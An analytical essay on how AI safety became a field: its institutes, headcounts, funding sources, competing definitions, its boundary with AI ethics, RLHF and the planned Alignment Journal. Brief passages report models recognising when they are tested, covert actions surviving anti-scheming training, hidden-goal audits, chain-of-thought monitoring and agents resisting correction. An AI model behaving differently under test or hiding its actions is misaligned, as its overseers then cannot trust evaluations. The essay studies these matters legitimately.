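| University centre | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2016 | Oxford had hosted its institute for 11 years |
| Training programme | MATS, which pairs junior researchers with mentors | 2021 | Shorter camps and workshops came earlier |
| Government institute | UK AI Safety Institute | 2023 | It grew out of a taskforce from earlier that year |
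| International association | International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | 2024 | Its subject includes ethics as well as safety |

MIRI had staff for years before it had a technical programme. In 2013 it turned from public outreach to the mathematics of idealised agents, including how they should make decisions. In Mullins's model, researchers agree on a programme before they get regular posts, but at MIRI the posts came first. A defender of Mullins could reply that the early staff already shared a question, which is all his first stage requires.

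The field's ideas then changed, and its oldest institutes did not survive the change as research organisations. By 2020 large neural networks looked like the most likely route to powerful AI, and many researchers turned from studying idealised agents to experimenting on real models. The Oxford institute closed in April 2024, and MIRI gave up most of its research that year for communications and policy. AI safety survived the change largely through new organisations, such as Anthropic and Redwood Research, which both opened in 2021, whereas Toulmin thought a discipline in theoretical crisis could survive through its existing departments.

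Teams inside companies can be even less secure. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power over four years, and disbanded it ten months later.

Much of the field also developed outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster) built their own intellectual ecosystem, avoiding academia's drawbacks but perhaps losing some of its strengths. The article points out that less than a decade ago a university laboratory could have afforded to train a language model, but OpenAI made the breakthrough that led to GPT. After that, anyone who wanted to study the most capable models needed access to a company's work, which gave researchers a practical reason to look outside universities. Many safety researchers post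 their results on web forums, where colleagues can comment the same day but peer review isn't required.

The international association formed late compared with the occupations Wilensky studied, which typically formed an association before seeking legal protection. Several governments already had AI safety institutes when the association started. It had about three staff working on safety in 2025. The *Alignment Journal* is newer than the association.

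### Counting the people

In 2025, an analyst posted the most recent full count of the field's workforce on an online forum. It estimated about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The analyst found 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The analyst's 2022 estimate was 400 full-time equivalents.

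Readers found both undercounts and overcounts in the list. A member of the Berkeley centre thought it had about 18 technical staff, but the list gave 10. The list gave 25 people for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. The list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The true total is probably higher, because the count misses many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety problems but don't call their work AI safety.

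The most important gap in the count is at companies. The technical list gives Anthropic 40 people, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, a total of 90. In March, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people making sure AI is safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Her estimate was rough and meant to sound alarmingly low, but a large airliner can carry about 300 passengers, more than three times the 90 technical staff listed.

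Nobody seems to have repeated the full count in 2026. A review of the field's hiring that spring forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships during the year, about twice the workforce counted in 2025. MATS says that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If half of the 2026 fellows did the same, the field would need at least a thousand new posts in one year, so presumably many of the fellows will have to work on something else.

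By Turner's test for a discipline, a field is secure when it can replace its own members. AI safety can now easily replace its junior researchers, although fellowships do not award degrees. It has much more trouble finding senior people to supervise them. Myers's finding that established scientists are expensive to redirect may help explain the imbalance, since a student gives up much less of a career to take a fellowship than a professor would.

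### Comparing money with papers

A dataset posted online in 2026 lets readers compare money and research in different parts of AI safety. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including 79 itemised grants worth about $764 million. It also counts papers on arXiv, an online archive where researchers post work before or without peer review. After removing duplicates, the compiler found 351 AI safety papers in 2021, 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025, nearly an elevenfold rise in four years.

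The compiler warned that the event counts reflect how many events the dataset collected, not how many happened. Recent years look busier partly because the compiler searched them more thoroughly. The paper counts depend on keywords, which are a proxy for research on a subject. A phrase may become common years after the work begins, and a broad phrase also picks up unrelated papers. The deduplicated total counts each paper only once, but it would still rise if researchers began to describe their usual work as AI safety. Some of the grant entries are government budgets for several years ahead, not money already spent.

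With those limits in mind, the order of money and research differs between four parts of the field.

| Direction | Itemised grants | Research | Apparent order | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | $0.4 million in 2018, $18.4 million in 2023 | Fewer papers than the money would predict | Money first | Governance researchers often publish reports and law articles, which arXiv misses |
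| Interpretability | About $1 million in total | 69 papers in 2021, 657 in 2025 | Papers first | Companies pay for much of the work |
| Evaluations | None before 2024, then about $97 million | Specialist testers at work from 2022 | Research first | The compiler filed Britain's 2023 budget under another heading |
| AI control | From 2021 | Formal agenda in 2023 | Money first | The compiler may have labelled early grants by what the recipient did later |

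In governance, money probably did come early. The yearly figures leave out 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found a policy centre at Georgetown University. That grant was three times the governance money recorded for 2023. The number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. This growth in people fits the institution-first pattern, but listing the same interest doesn't show that the researchers agree about anything. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 also made the subject urgent for both donors and researchers.

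Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, appears to show the opposite. The compiler compared each direction's papers with the number that its grants would predict:

score = papers ÷ (average papers per dollar × the direction's dollars)

A direction's score is its number of papers divided by the number expected for its grants at the field's average rate. If the field averaged 20 papers per million dollars, a direction with $1 million in grants and 740 papers would score 37. Interpretability scored 36.9, the highest of any direction. Taken at face value, this is good evidence that researchers can build up a subject with almost no dedicated funding.

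But the comparison leaves out company salaries and computing costs. Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI published an influential series on interpretability from 2020, and Anthropic continued the work from 2021. With the average held fixed, interpretability would need only about $38 million in total funding to score 1. If Anthropic's 40 listed researchers all worked on interpretability and cost $500,000 each a year, including computing, the company would spend more than that within two years. The $500,000 is an assumption, but it does not have to be very accurate to overturn the result. The dataset also counts venture capital separately, and the $50 million that investors put into the interpretability company Goodfire would be enough by itself, though it came too late to explain the earlier papers.

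Adding company money would also change the average, because companies fund evaluations and reinforcement learning from human feedback too, and papers on these have multiplied. Interpretability might still have more papers than its funding would predict, but the dataset is not enough to tell, because companies rarely publish what they spend on each kind of research.

Evaluations are tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities. ARC Evals, later called METR, started in 2022, and specialist testers examined GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Nearly all of the $97 million in itemised funding for evaluations arrived in 2024 and 2025, and about $76 million of the total came from government bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union. Working tests existed before most of this funding arrived, and they seem to have helped the subject win public money.

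Part of that delay comes from how the compiler sorted the grants. In 2023 Britain set aside £100 million for a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, which spends much of its time testing models. The compiler counted the money as field-building. If it is counted under evaluations instead, large-scale funding for evaluations began a year earlier, which nearly closes the gap between the first specialist testers and public money. Even the later date would not show that the methods were mature, because auditors still lack an agreed way to judge a model's dangers.

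The grants for AI control have a similar problem. Control researchers look for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to work against its users. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $25.4 million between 2021 and 2023, and another donor added $6.6 million in 2022, but Redwood set out its control agenda only in 2023. If the grants paid Redwood to look for a good idea and it found one, they are a good example of the institution-first pattern. However, Redwood worked on other problems first, including interpretability. Counting all its early grants as control funding makes that funding seem to start earlier than it did and understates the funding for interpretability.

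### From one donor to several governments

For most of its history, the field depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, whose yearly spending on technical AI safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017. Most of the 2017 figure was a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Spending peaked at $81.7 million in 2021.

A second large donor, the FTX Future Fund, launched and closed in 2022. It was the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange and pledged about $160 million at its launch. The dataset records only $18.7 million in AI safety grants from the fund before the exchange collapsed that November. Some recipients then had to return money.

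Governments began funding AI safety in 2023. Their grants in the dataset total about $339 million, or 44 per cent of all itemised grants, and more than two-thirds of this is British. Philanthropists gave $415 million. Their share would be larger if the dataset used Open Philanthropy's yearly totals, which add up to $304.5 million, instead of the $176.8 million in grants it lists individually. On these figures, governments have become the main source of new money, though philanthropists have still given more overall.

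Whitley's theory predicts that schools of thought will converge when they all have to satisfy the same funder, and AI safety's years of dependence on one donor offer a small test of it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews conducted from March 2023 to February 2024, found the field more divided than outsiders tend to assume. This counts slightly against Whitley, but eight years may be too short for convergence, and 17 people are a small sample. Open Philanthropy also funded groups with very different approaches, including MIRI, the Berkeley centre and Redwood, so a dominant funder can support variety if it wants to.

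Governments have been more willing to change the name of what they fund. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Later that year the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. (Open Philanthropy changed its own name that November, but neither its old name nor its new one mentions safety.)

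The British announcement is the better evidence that a sponsor can change a field's subject. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count work on bias as AI safety, but the government excluded it from the institute's focus, and no new result about bias had prompted the change. This fits Gieryn's view that a field's boundary moves with the interests of the people who draw it.

It is harder to show that researchers changed what they did. In April 2026 the British institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The institute had tested models' hacking abilities before it changed its name, and the models had become much better at hacking, so this report alone doesn't show a shift towards security work. The institute also kept funding alignment research. Comparing its publications from before and after February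 2025 would be a fairer way than looking at its name to test whether its work changed.

Investors may become a third kind of sponsor. The dataset records about $268 million in venture capital for safety companies, most of it for firms that protect AI systems from attack. Investors want a return, so they will probably favour problems that customers already pay to solve.

### Recruitment and research

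Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the field recruits people and produces research in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), longtermism (the view that affecting the far future is a moral priority) and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community". By this they mean a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Princeton CITP, the university research centre where they worked, lists the four parts of the community they examined:

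- online community-building, through career advice and web forums
- forecasts about AI
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

In their account, community-building and research sustain each other. A student might join a campus group, read about existential risk, take a job at an AI company and follow the latest safety papers on a forum. If the student later posts research there, it helps attract the next group of students. This resembles the joint pattern, except that the growth is in the number of people and papers. The cycle would continue even if those people kept disagreeing about which methods work.

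Ahmed described part of their method in *Episode 101* of Overthink, a philosophy podcast. In one study, they asked people who work on alignment what they do each day and how they know they are making progress. In another, they looked for people who did AI safety work, starting with the FTX Future Fund because it conveniently supported many kinds of project. But effective altruists ran the fund, so a search that begins there will find many people with ties to the movement. It would be less likely to find a robustness researcher in Beijing who had never heard of the fund, and it may make the field look more uniform than it is.

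Ahmed said in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that the fund had paid for some computer science professors to take time off teaching, and that they saw the money as just another grant. So the fund changed what these professors worked on without first persuading them of its philosophy. This supports her claim that the money had influence, but it weakens the claim that the people doing the work share one set of values.

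She also told Hendrix that forum users had advised one another to play down links with effective altruism. If that was common, outsiders would underestimate how closely the community's members coordinate. She compared this with research funded by the tobacco industry, where disclosure is normal, and called for similar disclosure in AI safety. Disclosure would also help historians of the field check whether a grant came before or after a researcher took up the subject.

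In a later interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed argued that philanthropists also spread the field's ideas by paying for journalists to work in major newsrooms. The size of this effect is hard to judge, because she also said that some of these journalists already held such views when they arrived. She estimated that about a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of influential people in AI came from AI safety, and worried that readers would take their views for the consensus. Such prominence is a form of recognition, but it is weak evidence that the ideas are mature.

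Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Jenna Burrell, one of its editors, told Hendrix that she had looked for papers about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Critics of AI safety had built a sympathetic venue for themselves, much as AI safety researchers had with their forums. Outsiders may therefore have tested the paper's argument less than they would have elsewhere, though that doesn't make it wrong.

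Safety researchers do not seem to have answered the paper at any length. When someone posted its abstract on a forum that many of them read, one reader's main complaint was that its point was unclear. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, accepted much of Ahmed's account of people concerned with existential risk, but argued that "safety" means different things to different groups. A 2022 White House document used the word for protection from discrimination as well as from faulty systems, while a 2024 California bill mainly concerned mass casualties and very large financial losses. Wang called AI safety a "boundary object", a loosely shared idea that lets groups work together without agreeing on a definition. On this view, the field's recognition may depend partly on keeping its subject vague.

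The FTX collapse could be a better test of whether money sustains the research, because the exchange failed for reasons unrelated to the quality of AI safety's ideas. The number of papers doubled the following year, which suggests that the field as a whole did not depend on FTX. The total doesn't show what the lost grants would have done, however, because ChatGPT appeared in the same month as the collapse and brought in new people and money. Researchers could instead compare projects that received their FTX money before the collapse with similar projects that lost it, and see which produced results that others used.

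## How far AI safety has separated as a subject

Institutes, grants and fellowships have given AI safety a workforce and a name over two decades. This support does not show whether its researchers agree about problems, methods and results, or whether those problems and methods differ from the ones in AI ethics and machine learning.

### Three definitions of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish three conceptions of AI safety and found that people often define the term in one way and use it in another. Wikipedia's article, for instance, first describes the field as concerned with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks.

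- *Safety Conception*: a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.
- *Catastrophic Conception*: AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems.
- *Engineering Conception*: AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, so a project belongs if it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards, estimating how likely they are and managing the risk.

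The three conceptions disagree about ordinary examples of research.

| Project | Safety | Catastrophic | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing hiring software for racial bias | Yes | No | Yes, if the auditor uses engineering methods |
| Arguing that advanced AI agents would seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Testing how a present model copes with hostile inputs | Yes | Only with a link to future catastrophes | Yes |
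| Proposing licences for very large models | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to prevent catastrophes | No |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety Conception partly because it explains why these projects belong together. Most technical safety researchers experiment on current models, whatever danger they have in mind. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text its developers trained it on. A definition that covers only the bomb-making instructions would split up research on a single cause.

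They also argue that the Safety Conception would prevent more harm, because a community that ranks projects purely by how much harm they would prevent should do better than one that excludes some projects in advance. Work on catastrophes could still come first, but only if it would prevent the most harm.

The second argument is nearly true by definition, because a longer list of options cannot hurt if choosing between them is easy. But a funder would find it hard to compare a proof about idealised agents with a study of biased hiring software. Specialists can judge work in their own area much better, which is one reason fields have boundaries. To complete the argument, Harding and Kirk-Giannini would need to show that the gain from a wider choice outweighs the loss from harder comparisons.

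Their definition also has the odd consequence that two teams could run the same experiment on a model's reliability and only one would be doing AI safety, because it wants to prevent accidents while the other wants to sell a better product. A shared aim can unite a field without separating its ideas from those of other fields. Engineers, doctors and psychologists all work on road safety without needing to share a theory. If the Safety Conception is right, AI safety is more like road safety than physics, and its mixture of methods is not a defect.

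The choice of definition will matter more once journals, funders and departments enforce it. At present, a bias researcher whom safety researchers ignore can go to another conference. If a university founded a department on the Catastrophic Conception, that researcher could not get a job there, and the department's students might never read the researcher's work.

### What the peer-reviewed papers are about

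In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) looked at what researchers had published instead of how they defined the field. On 1 November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by tracing work related to 11 influential papers. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not clearly state a need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

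Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled or corrupted data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included theoretical work on agents that modify themselves or resist correction, along with a few papers on existential risk. They concluded that AI safety continues the older work of making technology safe, and argued against defining it by existential risk.

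The review is good evidence that many researchers work on safety problems without any interest in human extinction, but much weaker evidence about their share of the field. "Robust" is the ordinary statistical word for a method that tolerates noise and outliers, so a search for it was bound to find many papers on those topics. The search also missed most preprints and all forum posts, where researchers worried about existential risk often publish. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledged this gap, and tracing work from influential papers filled only part of it.

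A search by topic also cannot show whether 383 papers come from one field or several. The terms in these papers formed four clusters: human and social concerns, the safe control of learning agents, the accuracy of classifiers, and attacks on neural networks. About a tenth of the papers presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments. Experimental papers were more common but frequently lacked such proofs. Researchers who do these two kinds of work may not accept each other's evidence.

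### The boundary with AI ethics

AI ethics researchers study problems such as unfair decisions, opaque systems and a lack of accountability for harm. Under the Safety Conception, much of this work would count as AI safety, but AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly publish separately. Roytburg and Miller measured this separation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, written for a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

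They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. From surveys of the two literatures they drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and a language model then checked whether each matching paper was relevant. For the 6,442 papers that remained, they calculated

score = safety matches ÷ (safety matches + ethics matches)

Each paper's score was the share of its safety and ethics keywords that were safety keywords, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75. By this measure, 45 per cent of papers were "pure safety" (a score of exactly 1), 46 per cent were "pure ethics" (a score of exactly 0) and 9 per cent were mixed. Authors were scored in the same way, across all their papers combined.

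Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. Roytburg and Miller's other figures imply that only about half would have done so if researchers had chosen collaborators without regard to community. The difference is large, but two features of the method probably exaggerate it.

- More than half of these authors (2,328 of 4,564) were mixed. The separate figures for safety authors (73.5 per cent) and ethics authors (68.2 per cent) fit the overall figure exactly if the calculation had only two groups. This suggests that it either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side.
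- Co-authors share the score of any paper they wrote together. Two people who wrote both their papers with each other must have identical scores, whatever they think about safety or ethics. Scoring each author only on papers written without the other would remove this effect.

The study's abstract attributes more than 85 per cent of the connections between the safety and ethics communities to 5 per cent of papers, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors that link safety researchers to ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Well-connected authors lie on most routes through any such network, so the concentration is very weak evidence about the boundary between the two fields.

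The reachability test is more informative. A chain of at most five links connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random. The two communities are further apart than they would be by chance, but not drastically.

Even a wide social gap would not prove that the ideas differ. People tend to write papers with colleagues who share their laboratory, employer or grant. Two teams that never meet might use the same tool for inspecting neural networks, one to look for deception and the other to look for racial bias. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the topics overlap. But their keywords cannot test this, because papers that use different words may contain the same statistics.

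The difference may be partly conceptual. If a bank's model unfairly rejects loan applicants, a safety researcher might look for a mistake in what the developers trained it to optimise. An ethics researcher is more likely to ask why the bank's past decisions were the standard and whose interests they served. Answering those questions takes evidence about the bank and its customers as well as the model. Researchers could test this difference directly by giving the same papers to referees from both communities and seeing whether they accept the same evidence.

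### What happened to human-feedback training

The boundary with machine learning has moved in the opposite direction, because machine learning researchers took over one of AI safety's most successful methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system towards a goal that nobody can write down precisely. People compare pairs of the system's outputs and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the original system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In the usual version, if outputs A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

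1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the probability that A is preferred to B is about 73 per cent. The method is useful because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, it is often easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2016 and 2017. Preprints on RLHF and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, a 71-fold increase, while AI safety preprints as a whole rose nearly elevenfold. These counts overstate the growth somewhat, because the search included newer terms that nobody was using in 2021. By 2025, such methods were a standard part of training commercial chatbots.

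RLHF is AI safety's best example of a result that later researchers build on without arguing for it again. But companies had a commercial reason to adopt it, since it made their models more helpful to customers, so its adoption does not show that machine learning researchers accepted the safety researchers' view of the dangers. The spread of RLHF also made AI safety less separate as a subject. A student can now learn the method in an ordinary machine learning course without reading anything about safety, and may hear less about how it fails.

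Whether this is a success depends on what the field is for. If the aim is to reduce harm, it hardly matters whether the people using a method call themselves safety researchers. It matters more to someone who wants AI safety to become a separate discipline, because a new department cannot easily claim a subject that computer science departments already teach.

Absorption also makes the field look less mature than it is. If machine learning researchers adopt each safety method that works as part of their own field, the work still called "AI safety" will consist largely of unsolved problems. Anyone judging the field's record should therefore include the results now treated as part of machine learning.

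Scalable oversight, an unsolved problem that follows directly from RLHF, has stayed within AI safety. RLHF depends on people being able to judge a system's outputs, which becomes harder as systems learn to do things their supervisors cannot. One proposal is debate, in which a system defends its answer against challenges from another system, often a copy of itself, and a person decides which one won. Researchers can test such proposals on subjects where the model performs better than the supervisor but worse than an expert. For example, a person with no medical training might use debate to get answers to medical questions from a model, and doctors would then check those answers. Such tests cannot be run on questions that nobody can answer, which is where oversight methods will matter most.

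### How to prove that something will not happen

Machine learning researchers usually try to show that a system can do something, while safety researchers often have to show that it will not. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that this requires different evidence, because one demonstration is enough to prove an ability but no number of passed tests can rule out a failure.

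Very low failure rates are hard to confirm by testing. Under a common statistical rule, if a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Passing 3,000 tests therefore supports a rate below about one in 1,000. Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which would take about three billion hours of testing to confirm. Navaie uses the aviation figure only as an analogy, because nobody has the data to set such a target for AI.

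The rule also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. When Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6, 16 to 26 per cent of benchmark transcripts showed signs that the model recognised it was being tested, compared with under 1 per cent of real-world use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would.

Researchers can disagree about whether a result is a success. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that a new kind of training had reduced a model's hidden actions about 30-fold but had not eliminated them. That is an excellent result by the usual standards of machine learning, but much less reassuring to someone who thinks a single hidden action could be disastrous.

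A standard of proof suited to this problem would give AI safety its own method, but its researchers do not yet seem to apply one consistently. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations in some detail, but only four reported worst-case results or results under attack. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main claim. Navaie concluded that independent verification cannot be common.

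Ten papers are too few to support a firm conclusion. If a fifth of all alignment papers cited such a check, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about one time in nine. The measure is also unfair to new work, because a paper can rarely cite a replication of its own new result. Searching for later papers that repeated the experiments would be a better test. The low number of worst-case results is stronger evidence, because the researchers could have reported such results at the time. Navaie, who judged the ten papers alone, is extending the study to at least 30 papers with a second judge.

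Some newer experiments give rival groups a way to compare methods. In 2025 Anthropic hid a goal in a model and asked investigators who did not know the goal to uncover it. The experimenters knew the right answer, as a regulator would if it planted faults to test auditors. Researchers who disagree about how likely hidden goals are could still agree on which method finds a planted one. Success in this test would be only a first step, because a goal that arose by accident might be harder to find.

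### Does AI safety need a paradigm?

Newcomers to AI safety often learn, for example from *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field*, that it is pre-paradigmatic.

There was plenty of support for this description in 2022. Some alignment researchers studied idealised agents, some tried to design systems that would learn what people want by assisting them, and others worked on methods for existing neural networks. Progress in one approach did not necessarily count as progress in the others, and at least one prominent researcher wrote that the field was fundamentally confused about what an agent is. In computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how hard they are to compute, a specialist can usually tell from a paper's summary what kind of result it contains and where it fits. An alignment researcher reading an alignment paper may first have to be convinced that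 its problem matters.

AI safety's lack of journals and professorships is weak evidence that the field is pre-paradigmatic, although some people also cite it. Journals and professorships are forms of recognition, which can come before a field has a common framework. Materials science, for example, had departments long before it had such a framework.

Those who accept the description disagree about what to do. Some want researchers to spend more time explaining their assumptions to one another, in the hope of building consensus on the foundations. Critics reply that researchers rarely reach a paradigm by averaging their opinions, and that a researcher should find out which problems the rival groups consider important and then solve one of them. The critics have the better reading of Kuhn, since electricians accepted Franklin's theory because it explained the Leyden jar, not because they had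 first agreed on what electricity was. But researchers who do not understand each other's assumptions may struggle to recognise a solution, so some explaining is still necessary.

Others think the description no longer fits the whole field. In interpretability, for example, many people can work in parallel on similar problems. The turn from idealised agents to experiments on real models also shows in the dataset of events in AI safety, where foundations and strategy fell from 67 per cent of entries in 2005–2013 (six of nine) to 6 per cent in 2024–2026. Newcomers preferred experiments and soon outnumbered the theorists, so the change did not require anyone to refute the older work.

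A more radical reply is that the field should not aim for a single paradigm. If researchers settled on one too early, they might lock in a definition of the problem that leaves out the real danger. On this view, the field should become good at replacing paradigms when they fail.

AI safety could also be viewed as an engineering field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that many engineering fields are best characterised by their objectives and methods rather than by the questions they try to answer. Kuhn left technology out of his account for a related reason. Bridge builders draw on mechanics, geology and materials science without waiting for one theory to unite them. AI safety researchers could likewise borrow from machine learning, security and psychology.

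The comparison with bridge building is persuasive about theory but much less so about evidence. Bridge builders can manage without a single theory because they share load tests, building codes and a long record of collapses. AI safety has no comparable record of catastrophes, and its researchers have not agreed on tests. The field may never need one paradigm, but it does need tests that rival groups accept. The comparison also leaves out philosophical work, such as the argument that advanced agents would seek power.

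### Where researchers agree now

Researchers agree more about which problems belong to the field than about which to work on first. For *Expert Survey* (2025), researchers from industry, academia and civil society rated the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical work on reliability and security, in 20 categories. A list that long is easy to accept because nearly everyone can find their own work on it. Earlier agendas, including the 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus, had not explicitly ranked research directions, and the survey's organisers worried that without guidance, funders and newcomers would follow the most visible laboratories.

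Rivals agree most clearly on the narrower problem of how to monitor a model's chain of thought. This is the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before answering. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the British institute signed a joint paper on checking this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They treated such monitoring as a limited opportunity that developers should try to preserve. Agreement among competing organisations on an open problem is one of the signs of maturity, though this agreement would be more impressive if it included theorists who doubt that present models are a good guide to the danger.

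The deepest remaining disagreement is probably about whether future AI systems will be similar enough to today's for the lessons of current experiments to carry over. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that anyone who claims these experiments reduce the risk of a future catastrophe has to assume they will. Two researchers can therefore accept every detail of an experiment and still disagree about whether it matters.

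Researchers could test part of the assumption that their findings carry over to new models. Before each new generation, they could write down which findings should still hold, and then check. A long run of correct predictions ought to persuade some doubters. It would not show what happens when a model first becomes too capable for its supervisors to check, because no earlier model would have reached that point.

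## Whether AI safety should build its own journals, departments and careers now

The founders of the Alignment Journal announced it in early 2026, without waiting for researchers to settle that disagreement, and thought submissions might begin in April. Its editors started inviting selected papers in September and planned to open submissions to everyone at some point in October. In the first week of October it was unclear whether they had done so.

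Jess Riedel, a physicist, and Dan MacKinlay manage the journal. Eight senior editors decide what to publish, and the seven advisers include Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF. The first year's money comes from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools gifts from several donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has added more, and NTT Research, where Riedel works, provides in-kind support. Both funds already supported AI safety, so the journal's existence is little evidence of what universities think of the field.

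### Paying people to review

In *An Alignment Journal* (April 2026), the journal's founders, Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues, criticised every existing venue. They thought traditional journals were slow, expensive and often unfamiliar with alignment. Machine learning conferences are faster, but their reviewers are rushed, and the founders thought the conferences favoured short-term gains in capability over understanding. Workshops filter papers poorly and don't provide the formal publications researchers need for their careers. A few popular posts on web forums get close scrutiny, but most get little expert review.

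The founders concluded that careful reviewers are scarce and that the journal should pay them, probably $500 to $2,000 a paper. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer gets $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent report. Each week saved before a four-week deadline adds $100, and writing a public summary adds $300. An excellent report on a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early and with the summary, would therefore earn

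2 × (100 + 20 × 20) + 2 × 100 + 300 = $1,500

The founders call the summary a reviewer abstract, and it appears beside the authors' own abstract. It describes a paper's strengths, its weaknesses and who would benefit from reading it. The journal will normally name the reviewers of accepted papers, and reviewers can sign the abstract they write.

The founders tried a cheaper version at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, for about $850 a paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to reply to authors afterwards. The trial is weak evidence that payment works, because the reviewers also had a conference deadline and the organisers had not yet paid anyone when they described the results. According to the Alignment Journal, payment could look to outsiders like a way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money, and most government employees cannot accept it.

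### Recording a subject or creating one

The journal's main scope rule is that a paper's central claim should still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. A theorem would pass, and so might a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Editors will normally reject benchmark papers without review, along with tests of dangerous capabilities that add no theory. They will also reject reports of what someone found inside a model, unless the paper makes a formal claim about what such findings can establish. For now they are unlikely to consider work on ethics, governance or security engineering.

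These rules are what Gieryn called boundary-work. The rule on benchmarks separates alignment from machine learning, and the one on ethics and governance separates it from AI ethics. When a commenter asked whether the journal would accept speculative philosophy, Riedel replied that even a slight appearance of softness could hurt a new technical journal. Tyndall similarly described science in different ways depending on whom he had to impress.

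The journal may simply lack editors who understand governance papers well enough to review them, and the founders expect the scope to change as the board grows. If they recruited a governance specialist and still turned them away, Gieryn's explanation would look stronger.

The journal cannot reflect an agreement across AI safety, because its founders wrote that alignment has few settled methodological conventions (Alignment Journal). Its rules would also exclude much of what researchers do agree on. The 2025 joint paper on monitoring chains of thought was largely a statement of position about one kind of model. Under the present rules, the editors might have rejected the 2017 work on RLHF, their adviser's best-known idea, because it showed that a training method performed well on video games and simulated robots without much theory to explain why.

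The founders may still be recognizing a smaller community that already exists. They already had links with a series of conferences on mathematical approaches to alignment, so a network came before the journal, as Mullins's model predicts. But the network's members don't share a standard for judging results. Daniel Herrmann, who reviewed a paper on decision theory for the ODYSSEY trial, wrote that progress might be possible if the field could agree on what makes a decision problem "fair".

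Comments like Herrmann's could help researchers identify what they need to settle. They would also leave dated evidence of whether reviewers come to accept one another's standards, something historians of most fields have to infer from other sources. However, authors who cannot accept a reviewer's abstract may withdraw their paper, and then nothing is published, so the sharpest disagreements are the most likely to be missing from that evidence.

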